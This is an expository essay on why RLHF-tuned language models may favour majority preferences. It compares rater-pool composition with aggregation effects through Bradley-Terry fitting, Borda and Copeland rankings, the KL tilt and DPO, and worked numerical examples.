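# Does preference aggregation or rater composition make AI models follow the majority?

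## How rater judgments become model behavior, and the two explanations of majority dominance

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then tune it on human judgments. People called raters (also "annotators" or "labelers"), who together form the rater pool, compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

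Raters often disagree, and critics charge that the tuned models side with the majority. A model shows majority-dominated behavior when it gives the responses that a minority prefers less often than that minority's share of the population would warrant. One possible cause is pool composition, the share of each group in the rater pool, weighted by how many judgments each group supplies. The other is preference aggregation, meaning any step that turns conflicting judgments into one training signal or one behavior. If aggregation is the cause, even a pool that mirrors the population would yield a model that follows the majority. A developer would address the first cause by recruiting different raters and the second by changing the training method.

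### One disputed prompt, from raters to model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often raters disagree about which of two responses is better. Excluding ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four raters per pair, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the raters split between a 356-word response that lists factors to consider and a 53-word response that leaves the choice to personal preference. In samples of the disagreements sorted by hand, length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or from vague prompts.

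Suppose 60% of the population firmly prefers the short necklace answer and 40% firmly prefers the long one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, which starts with a model already trained on example answers. The model generates two responses to each prompt, and raters pick the one they prefer.

If several raters judge the same pair, the developer may merge their choices into one label before training, which can erase disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this merging as a separate step of the pipeline. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats tuning as a kind of voting, reports that many prominent deployments use majority-vote labeling and discard the split as noise. If five raters divide three to two on the necklace, the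 label records only that the short answer won. Over many such prompts, with five raters drawn at random each time, the 40% who like long answers would win the vote on only about 32% of prompts.

Some developers filter more heavily. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result. If five raters gave 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, the label would be 2, and the two dissenting scores would not affect it. If only three raters scored the pair and gave 2, 2 and −2, the team would drop it. The team excluded pairs whose three closest scores were more than two points apart, because it took such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed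 something. It kept pairs that averaged out to a tie in the public release but did not train reward models on them.

One argument for merging judgments is that some raters contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns against reading every inconsistency as a difference in values. In its data on harmfulness, the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so their answers lowered the average rather than just adding noise. This is a good reason to check raters for consistency, but a weaker reason to use majority-vote labeling, which removes consistent dissenters along with careless ones.

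Next the developer fits a reward model, a model that gives each response a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If 60% of the choices favor the short necklace answer, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After the five-rater majority vote, about 68% of labels on prompts of this kind favor the short answer, and the gap nearly doubles to about 0.77, even though no rater's preference has changed.

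Fitting one score to each response can lose information about disagreement among raters, even when the developer keeps every individual choice. A score gap of 0.41 fits a population in which 60% of people always pick the short answer and 40% never do equally as well as a population of identical people who each pick it six times in ten. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy readings of one shared standard. With more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them by Borda score, the average probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative.

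Finally, the developer tunes the language model to earn high scores while holding it near its starting behavior. Formally, tuning maximizes the average score minus a penalty, 1/k times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's response probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The number k is the tilt strength. In the ideal case, where training finds the exact optimum,

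tuned probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(k × score).

Disagreement can also disappear at this stage, because a large k turns even a small gap in scores into a large gap in how often the model gives each response.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula to express a response's score in terms of the ratio of its tuned probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the developer puts the scores of two responses into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

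### Two claims and how to test them

The composition claim is that models neglect some people because the rater pool includes too few of them or collects too few of their judgments. If so, changing each group's share of the raters or judgments, while keeping the method fixed, should change the model's behavior. The way raters are recruited gives the claim some initial plausibility. Coyne recounts that OpenAI wrote that it was aligning its 2022 InstructGPT model to its own researchers' preferences, and that it used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off for rater applicants. Such a screen favors people who judge as the researchers do, whatever its merits as quality control.

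For the claim to hold, groups must also differ in what they prefer, and they do, though more by some demographic traits than others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how demographic groups ranked a set of language models, and found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. A pool with the wrong age mix could therefore matter more than one with the wrong political mix, at least for judgments of that kind. Testing the claim itself requires training models on feedback from different groups and comparing the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) did this, for instance by training one model on feedback from liberal raters and another on feedback from conservative raters.

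The aggregation claim is that models follow the majority because of how the training method combines raters' judgments. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that majority voting and averaging suppress minority viewpoints. If so, majority dominance should persist even in a representative pool, one whose group shares match those of a stated target population. It should also shrink when the developer keeps the same raters but changes how the method handles their disagreement.

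*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest illustration of the first prediction. Its population has two groups, one slightly larger than the other, and each prefers a different response. The data reflect the true shares, so neither group is underrepresented. If the developer maximizes the score without keeping the model near its starting behavior, the model always gives the larger group's response. A tiny shift in the shares that reversed the majority would make it always give the other response. This result is derived for an extreme setting, and ordinary tuning does restrain the model, so how much the majority dominates in practice has to be measured.

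Arrow's impossibility theorem, which supporters of the aggregation claim sometimes cite, supports that claim less than it seems to. The theorem comes from voting theory and shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. The position paper for personalized preferences concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to RLHF and cites it only as motivation. Even if no rule is neutral, that would not show that the rule in use favors the majority.

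The two claims are compatible because group shares are an input to training, and the aggregation method determines how they affect the model's behavior. In the necklace example, if recruiters happened to hire mostly people who like long answers, the tuned model would lean toward long answers even though most of the population wants short ones. Making the pool representative would reverse the lean. The model might then give the short answer 95% of the time, although only 60% of the population prefers it, and recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change that figure.

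Coyne therefore treats a representative pool and a better aggregation rule as separate reforms, since a reward model does not necessarily reflect a representative pool even when a developer has one. He also distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of differences without matching the proportions of any population. HelpSteer3-Preference recruited broadly, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, but the filter described above then removed much of what they disagreed about.

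Merging judgments can also give a group less influence on the labels than its share of the rater pool, even when recruiters have included it in the right proportion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites Prabhakaran and colleagues, who found that majority voting over labels can under-represent sociodemographic groups. A researcher who sees only the finished model could easily blame the result on poor recruitment.

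### Which minority?

"Minority" refers to two sets of people here. A demographic minority is a small group defined by a trait such as age, ethnicity or religion. A preference minority is whoever prefers the less popular response to a given prompt. A white American man who wants the 356-word necklace answer is in the preference minority on that prompt, while a member of a small religious community who wants the 53-word answer is in the majority. Their positions may be reversed on the next prompt. A person can also be in the minority in several ways at once. The position paper notes that users with unusual tastes in formality, level of detail and style get a model that suits them on none of these.

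Group membership is often a poor guide to preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) offered people in five countries responses that leaned toward opposite poles of a value dimension, and found that preferences differed substantially within every country. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) measured how often three language models agreed with human raters on four labeling tasks. The best predictor of agreement was how much the raters disagreed among themselves about an item, and demographic group mattered less. That study had the models label texts and did not tune them on anyone's preferences, so it bears only indirectly on RLHF.

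The distinction affects what changing the rater pool can achieve. If the taste for long answers is equally common in every demographic group, changing the proportions of those groups will not alter the 60 to 40 split, and even a pool that matches the census exactly will still contain a preference minority. If the taste is concentrated among, say, older people, the pool's age mix strongly affects the split.

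### Two measures of harm

One way to measure harm is to count how often the model gives the response that the minority prefers. Kim and colleagues divide the probability that the model gives a response by the share of the population that ranks it first. A ratio of 1 means exact proportionality. If 40% of people want the long necklace answer and the model gives it 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.25. The measure suits questions of taste and contested values but is a poor fit for factual questions. Rafailov and colleagues remark that nobody would want a model to assert a common misconception in half its answers because half of all people believe it.

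The other measure is welfare, or how much people lose from the response they get. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the average utility the best possible model would give users, divided by the average utility the tuned model gives them. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and higher values mean greater loss.

Distortion can differ between two cases even when the frequency ratio is the same. Suppose the model always gives the short necklace answer, and the 60% who prefer it value it at 0.6 and the long one at 0.5. If the other 40% value the short answer at 0.5 and the long one at 0.6, average utility is 0.56, no other behavior does better, and distortion is 1. If that 40% instead value the short answer at 0.1 and the long one at 0.9, average utility falls to 0.40, while always giving the long answer would yield 0.66, so distortion is 1.65. The frequency ratio for the long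 answer is zero in both cases. The raters' choices are also the same if each person always picks the response they value more. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that, under the usual assumptions about how people choose, populations with different average welfare can produce the same comparison data.

Distortion is also an average over everyone, so a heavy loss to a very small group may barely change it. To measure the minority's own loss, a researcher has to ask its members how much they value each response, because the standard comparison records only which of two responses they prefer.

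## What fitting a Bradley-Terry reward does with disagreement

When a prompt has only two responses, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the higher score to the one that more raters choose. With three or more, the fit ranks responses by Borda score, and a majority may prefer another response to the top-ranked one.

### The proof and what it assumes

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation of this result to the mathematician Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They focused on what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives another version of the result.

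The proof in the survey by Halpern and colleagues is short. Fix a prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. Let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training minimizes the average, over randomly drawn pairs, of

−P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Now nudge the score of one response y and hold the others fixed. The loss changes at a rate proportional to the average, over randomly drawn alternatives z, of

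σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z),

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit this rate is zero for every response, because otherwise a further nudge would lower the loss. The average predicted share for y therefore equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score.

This equality implies that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. All responses face the same pool of alternatives, so the average predicted share for y is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. The fit reproduces each response's average success against the whole pool, but it may get individual pairs badly wrong.

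The theorem idealizes training by assuming unlimited data, so that the developer knows the true share for every pair. It also lets each response's score vary independently, whereas a real reward model computes all scores from one shared set of parameters. Finally, it requires that a best fit exist. If every rater prefers y to everything else, there is no best fit, because widening y's lead always improves the fit and y's score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle that case by adding a small penalty on large scores, and prove that the ranking still follows the Borda score when all pairs are equally likely to come up.

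### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which gives aid to students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so tuning the chatbot on their answers makes it mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but deprives low-income students of advice they need to afford college.

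Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot gives the aid information, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. Average utility changes by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so giving the information does more good than harm. But only 20% of students would choose the response that contains the information, so that response gets a fitted score of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, relative to the one without it. The score would be the same if the low-income students gained a hundred times as much.

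This happens even if the pool is representative. If low-income students are 20% of all students and 20% of raters, the fit ranks the information lower. With these gains and losses, the information raises average utility whenever low-income students make up more than 1 in 11 students (about 9%), but the fit ranks it higher only if they make up more than half of the pool. When their share is between those two figures, a representative pool produces a ranking that lowers average utility.

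The paper's version of the example mixes the two causes, because it also assumes a customer base skewed toward high incomes. If 60% of all students had low incomes but only 20% of customers did, a reward fitted to a representative pool would rank the aid information first, so the pool's composition would be at fault. The example supports the claim about aggregation only if low-income students are a minority of the people the chatbot serves.

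### When the fit agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the fit ranks responses exactly as average utility would. Each person's value for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. The theorem requires these deviations to be independent across responses and to follow the same distribution for every response. It also requires a mild condition that rules out odd distributions but allows normal and uniform ones. A response with a higher average then wins more often against each alternative than a response with a lower average does, so the Borda score ranks responses in the same order as the average.

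In the Pell Grant example, the deviations are distributed differently for the two responses. If the ordinary content is worth 0 to everyone, its deviations are all zero, while the deviations for the aid information are −2.2 for 80% of students and +8.8 for the rest. Independence is also a strong assumption when raters belong to groups with shared values. If liking one conservative answer predicts liking another, the deviations are not independent and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem therefore fits idiosyncratic taste better than the group differences that worry critics of RLHF.

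Outside those conditions, the two standards can differ because a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people, where each person's percentile is the fraction of alternatives that this person values less. Someone who would be ruined without a response and someone who mildly prefers it can both put it at the 90th percentile, and they count equally. This equal weighting badly hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

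### A compromise can beat the majority's favorite

So far the fitted reward has matched the majority's preference, because the Borda score and a majority vote always agree when there are two responses. They can disagree when there are three. Suppose a user asks which of two jobs to accept. Response A firmly recommends one job, response B compares the two and leaves the choice open, and response C declines to advise. Suppose also that 55% of the population ranks A first, B second and C third. The other 45% dislike being told what to do and rank B first, C second and A third.

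| Response | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (firm recommendation) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2 |
| B (open comparison) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1 |
| C (declines) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 | 0 |

A is the first choice of a majority and beats each alternative head to head, so voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner. But B gets the highest score. In the best fit, B scores about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C. Those scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. This error arises because B has a single score, which must also reflect its unanimous win over C.

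Here the majority loses out. If the starting model gave the three responses equally often, tuning with k = 1 would make it give B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. By the frequency ratio that Kim and colleagues use, A gets 0.59 times its proportional share and B gets 1.23 times its share. So Bradley-Terry fitting favors the majority when a prompt has two opposed responses, but it may do the reverse when a compromise is available.

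The fit can also fail to rank responses by average utility even when the majority preference in every pair does. Suppose the 55% value A, B and C at 10, 2 and 0, and the 45% value them at 0, 3 and 2. Average utility is then 5.5 for A, 2.45 for B and 0.9 for C. For every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average, but the fit still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

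Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favor broadly acceptable responses. A response scores well if few people object to it strongly, while a polarizing response scores badly even if many people love it. They note that the standard complaint about the Borda rule is that it rewards blandness. The effect could help a minority that finds the majority's favorite intolerable, since it can help to block that response, as the 45% do here, but a minority that wants something most other people dislike gets very little.

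A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the penalty on polarizing responses. They numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an alternative at its number. From 0.8 up, half of the raters valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so average utility kept rising with the number. By their definitions, the Borda score drops there from about 0.90 to 0.45. The scores they fitted to comparisons closely tracked the Borda score, not average utility.

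Their test on real data used conflicting instructions rather than raters who disagreed. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. Pooling produced a compromise between the two standards, but this result cannot confirm that the compromise followed the Borda score in particular.

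### The choice of alternatives

A Borda score is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives the developer generates. In the job example, B leads A only because of C, the response that declines to advise. If the starting model never produced C, raters would compare only A and B, and A would come first. B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the alternatives, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

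Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem. A language model tends to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each one counts as a separate alternative. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, proved that adding near-copies of one response can shift the scores of others. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses closer to it than to any other candidate, so that responses with many near-copies count for less. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

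Raters can also exploit the averaging by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% in the job example falsely ranked C above B, the totals would become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and their favorite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this incentive from the Borda rule. A rater would have to know a lot about the other raters' answers to benefit.

### Majority votes and single labels

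Majority-vote labeling changes the ranking rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to majority labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins. Replacing every share above one half with 1 and every share below it with 0 turns the Borda total in the earlier theorem into this count. In the job example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A moves to the top.

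This makes majority-vote labeling the more majoritarian of the two practices. The Copeland rule treats a 55% win and a 99% win alike, so the strength of the minority's opposition to A no longer matters. Xiao and colleagues still recommend majority-vote labeling where developers collect several judgments per pair, because it guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first.

The theorem assumes that the vote reveals what most of the population prefers, but a small panel's vote often doesn't. With five randomly drawn raters per pair, A would beat B in only about 59% of votes. If a reward model pooled such labels over many similar prompts, it would still rank B above A. A would rank higher only if it won more than two-thirds of the votes, which takes roughly twenty raters per pair. In practice, panels of three to five raters move the result toward the majority's preference but may not make the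 majority's preferred response rank higher.

Xiao and colleagues also defend ordinary RLHF. They argue that it works well, despite violating many principles of voting theory, because developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and standard training is the same as the Copeland version. They prove that if one response wins all of its recorded comparisons, the fitted reward ranks it first.

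The proof is sound, but it concerns agreement with the recorded labels, not with the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the job example. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.45, while A wins both of its comparisons with probability about 0.30. In the remaining cases the labels form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the fit gives all three the same score. The theorem therefore applies to B as the winner more often than to A, although A is the population's Condorcet winner.

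A reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once, and labels on similar prompts affect the same parameters. The average of those labels tends toward the population's shares, which would bring back the Borda ranking. The one-label assumption also does not hold for every dataset, since MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference collected several judgments per pair. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behavior under this assumption "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labeling.

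### Axioms and attempts to satisfy them

Much of the criticism of Bradley-Terry fitting uses axioms, conditions that a reasonable way of combining preferences should meet. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, concentrates on two. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices over all pairs form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

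The fit in the job example violates pairwise majority consistency, because majorities rank A over B over C but the fit puts B first. It respects Pareto optimality, as does any fit with free scores, but real reward models lack free scores. Micha reports that when the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both axioms, so it can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

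*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens. When raters disagree about many pairs, any large weight produces a confident error on somebody's choices, which adds a lot of loss, so the disagreement limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, training chooses the weights that lower the loss most. This favors comparisons that recur often in the data and comparisons between responses whose features differ greatly. If everyone agrees on a pair whose responses differ only slightly, in a direction that matters little to the rest of the data, the weights chosen for the other pairs can order it the wrong way round.

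Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from small neural networks of any fixed width with suitably bounded parameters. Their constructed examples don't show how often a deployed reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Unanimity is rare among many human raters, so the paper mostly treats the "voters" as a handful of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by which a developer judges responses.

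Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give another reason why making a reward model more flexible helps only up to a point. They split the model's error into two parts. The first comes from features that treat different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The second comes from any cycles in people's combined preferences, which a single score for each response can't represent. Richer features tend to expose more of these cycles. In experiments on three preference datasets, total error was often lowest when the features had an intermediate level of detail.

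Hollender and Kraiczy had more success by changing the data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the differences between compared responses cover every direction uniformly and are rescaled to the same length. The fitted reward then satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two voters differ. Uniform coverage without equal lengths is not enough. A developer could easily rescale comparisons, but uniform coverage might require reweighting the loss or collecting more data, and they do not test either on a real dataset.

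Pairwise majority consistency still fails in this idealized setting. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that their reweighting secures only Pareto optimality, although Dong and colleagues credit it with enforcing both axioms.

Other methods achieve both. Micha describes leximax Copeland subject to PO, a rule that builds a ranking from the number of majority contests each response wins while respecting unanimous preferences. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep the weighted sum but add a separate correction to each response's score, seeking the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. When majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of the conflicting ones.

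These corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a developer cannot apply them to new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore offer a second version that also penalizes the weighted sum for each pair it gets wrong, and they deploy only the weighted sum. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of human judgments, the weighted sum broke the two axioms 16.12% less often than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit of the same form. The gain is modest, and the guarantee no longer applies to the deployed scores.

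None of these repairs is designed to help minorities. Pareto optimality protects preferences that everyone shares, while pairwise majority consistency protects majorities and would require the aid information to rank lower in the Pell Grant example. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable. If a share p of votes favors one side, the axiom requires that side to win completely when p is just above 0.5 and to lose completely when p is just below it, but a developer might prefer something in between.

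Xiao and colleagues propose a different standard for such cases, which they call preference matching. If three raters prefer one response and two prefer the other, the model should give the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. Bradley-Terry fitting meets this standard whenever a single set of scores can reproduce the population's shares, which is always possible with two responses. In the necklace example, the score gap of 0.41 converts back to a 60–40 split, so the fitted scores still contain the minority's share at this stage.

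## How optimization magnifies a majority, and when a different pool changes the result

When a prompt has two responses, Bradley-Terry fitting preserves the raters' split exactly, as in the necklace example. If p is the share of judgments that favor the less popular response, that response's score minus the other's is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the split. Any magnification of the majority must therefore happen before the fit, through majority-vote labeling, or after it, when the developer tunes the language model.

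### The odds after tuning

Since a response's tuned probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × score), dividing the minority response's tuned probability by the majority response's leaves

tuned odds = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^k,

where the odds are the probability of the minority's response divided by that of the majority's response. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often and k = 1, the tuned model reproduces the split among the judgments. Setting k = 2 squares the odds, and k = 10 raises them to the tenth power.

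How often the tuned model gives the minority's response, from even starting odds (author's calculation):

| Minority's share of judgments | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | about 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% |
| 45% | 45% | 40.1% | 11.85% |

In the necklace example, the 40% who like long answers would get one 31% of the time at k = 2 and 1.7% of the time at k = 10. A k below 1 has the opposite effect, because it leaves the model closer to the even split it started from. At k = 0.5, a 10% minority would get the response it prefers 25% of the time.

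Majority-vote labeling magnifies the majority further. With five raters per prompt, it widens the necklace score gap from 0.41 to 0.77, which has the same effect as multiplying k by 1.9. At k = 10, this reduces the long answer's frequency from 1.7% to about 0.05%.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes that the starting odds matter too. If the starting model gives the long necklace answer 20% of the time, tuning with k = 1 lowers that to 14%, although 40% of raters want that answer. If the starting model gives it 80% of the time, tuning lowers that to 73%. A model can therefore neglect or favor a minority because of tendencies it acquired before any rater compared its responses.

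DPO has a parameter, usually written β, that equals 1/k. Developers often set it to 0.1, so k = 10. The last column of the table therefore shows what DPO would produce at its theoretical optimum, but real training may not reach that point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of tuning methods, notes that DPO enforces the limit on the model's movement only at the optimum, not during training. A run that stops early may magnify the majority less than the formula predicts.

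In practice, training can also overshoot. A pair with only one judgment is unanimous by default, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two responses. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO as prone to overfitting when preferences are this clear-cut. Conflicting judgments on similar prompts limit the effect.

### How much a different pool can change

Under the same formula, changing the pool has the most effect near an even split, where each percentage point that a group gains in the pool adds about k points to the frequency of its preferred response. At k = 10, raising a group's share of the judgments from 45% to 55% raises that frequency from about 12% to about 88%. Raising the share from 10% to 30% raises the frequency only to 0.02%.

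The next table (author's calculation) compares two underrepresented groups. In each case, everyone in the group prefers one response and everyone else prefers the other. The starting odds are even, and k is 10 unless the developer lowers it to 1. The last four columns show how often the model gives the group's preferred response.

| Group's share of population | Group's share of pool | No change | Representative pool | k = 1 | Both changes |
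|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.7% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | about 0% | 0.02% | 10% | 30% |

For the group that makes up half the population, a representative pool solves the whole problem, and lowering k solves most of it. For the group that makes up 30%, a representative pool achieves almost nothing unless the developer also lowers k. The effect of correcting the pool therefore depends on the training method. At k = 1, each percentage point of correction shifts the model's behavior by one percentage point, whatever the split. At k = 10, a correction can reverse the model's behavior on closely divided prompts but has little effect on lopsided ones.

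Real groups overlap in their preferences, which further shrinks the effect of changing the pool. Suppose 60% of a group and 35% of everyone else prefer long answers. Raising the group's share of the pool from 10% to 30% then raises the overall preference for long answers only from 37.5% to 42.5%. At k = 1, the model gives long answers 5 percentage points more often. At k = 10, the frequency of long answers rises from 0.6% to 4.6%, nearly an eightfold increase, but the model still gives short answers more than 95% of the time.

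Changing the raters can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on how evenly the prompts divide people and how strongly the model is tuned. If an experiment finds no effect at high k on prompts where most people agree, rater composition could still matter under other conditions.

### Oversampling a group and weighting its judgments

A developer who wants a group to count for more can collect more judgments from its members or give their existing judgments more weight in training. The two are equivalent in expectation. Halpern and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry loss as a sum with one term per comparison. If a group supplies a share a of the judgments and the developer multiplies its terms by w, the group contributes a × w times its average loss. If the developer instead recruits until the group supplies a share b, the group contributes b times the same average. With w = b/a for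 every group, the two losses are equal for every possible reward model, so the same reward model minimizes both. This also holds for DPO, because its loss has the same form.

In practice, adding raters produces less noise than giving existing raters more weight, because new raters bring new information while extra weight repeats the same people's judgments, including their mistakes. If 20 of 100 raters get a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1, a standard formula from survey statistics puts the effective sample size at 64. The two methods also stop being equivalent if the developer takes a majority vote before applying the weights. New raters can change which side wins the vote, but weighting the resulting label cannot restore the dissenting judgments that the vote discarded.

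In the Pell Grant example, low-income students are 20% of the raters, so each would need a weight above 4 for the fit to rank the aid information first. Tuning makes that threshold sharp. If the starting odds are even and k = 10, the chatbot would give the information about 5% of the time with a weight of 3 and about 90% of the time with a weight of 5.

This equivalence blurs the contrast between the two explanations, because a weight in the loss looks like a change to the aggregation method but has exactly the same effect as changing the pool. In the Pell Grant example, the weight wouldn't correct underrepresentation, since low-income students already have their proper share of the pool. The developer would be deciding that their preferences should count for more than their numbers warrant, perhaps because they have more at stake.

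Recruitment and weighting change the share of judgments that favors a response, while k and majority-vote labeling change the rule that turns this share into how often the model gives that response. With enough information, a developer could use weights to cancel the effect of k. For the model to give the minority's response in proportion to its support, p, each minority judgment would need a weight of ((1 − p)/p)^(1 − 1/k). At k = 10, that is about 2.1 for a 30% minority and 7.2 for a 10% minority. Because the right weight and the people who should receive it differ from prompt to prompt, no fixed weight for a demographic group can keep responses proportional to support. Setting k to 1 does so on every two-response prompt whose starting odds are even.

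### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which tuning leaves a minority's preference with almost no influence. Their paper introduced the preference-matching standard and predates *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, which has the same lead author. They assume that the reward model represents the raters' split perfectly and show that the tuned model can still depart from it. This supports the aggregation claim, since neither a bad pool nor a bad reward model can be responsible. They report that a response preferred by more than 70% of raters ends up with over 99% of the probability at k = 10. With even starting odds, the formula above gives a lower threshold of about 61%.

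But they emphasize the starting model most. If it almost never gives one of two responses, ordinary tuning will hardly ever give it either, and replacing the Kullback-Leibler penalty with other standard measures of distance does not help. To see how common this imbalance is, they sampled pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the starting model gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is the cause, because each added word lowers a text's probability.

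That measurement is of individual texts, which limits what we can infer from it about minorities. Any particular 356-word necklace answer is far less probable than a particular 53-word one, but there are many more possible 356-word answers. A starting model can therefore give long answers often even though each one is rare.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the tuned model match the reward model's split. Call the penalty term R(π), where π is the probability the model gives a response. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between responses must not change the objective, so r + R(π) + π × R′(π) has to be the same for every response. For the model to match the split, r must equal log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

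d/dπ [π × R(π)] = −log π + constant,

and the solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy of the model's responses, which measures how spread out they are. Maximizing the score plus this term makes each response's probability proportional to exp(score). The starting odds drop out, and the exponent k is fixed at 1. In the necklace example, the model would give the long answer 40% of the time whatever it did before. They want this only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

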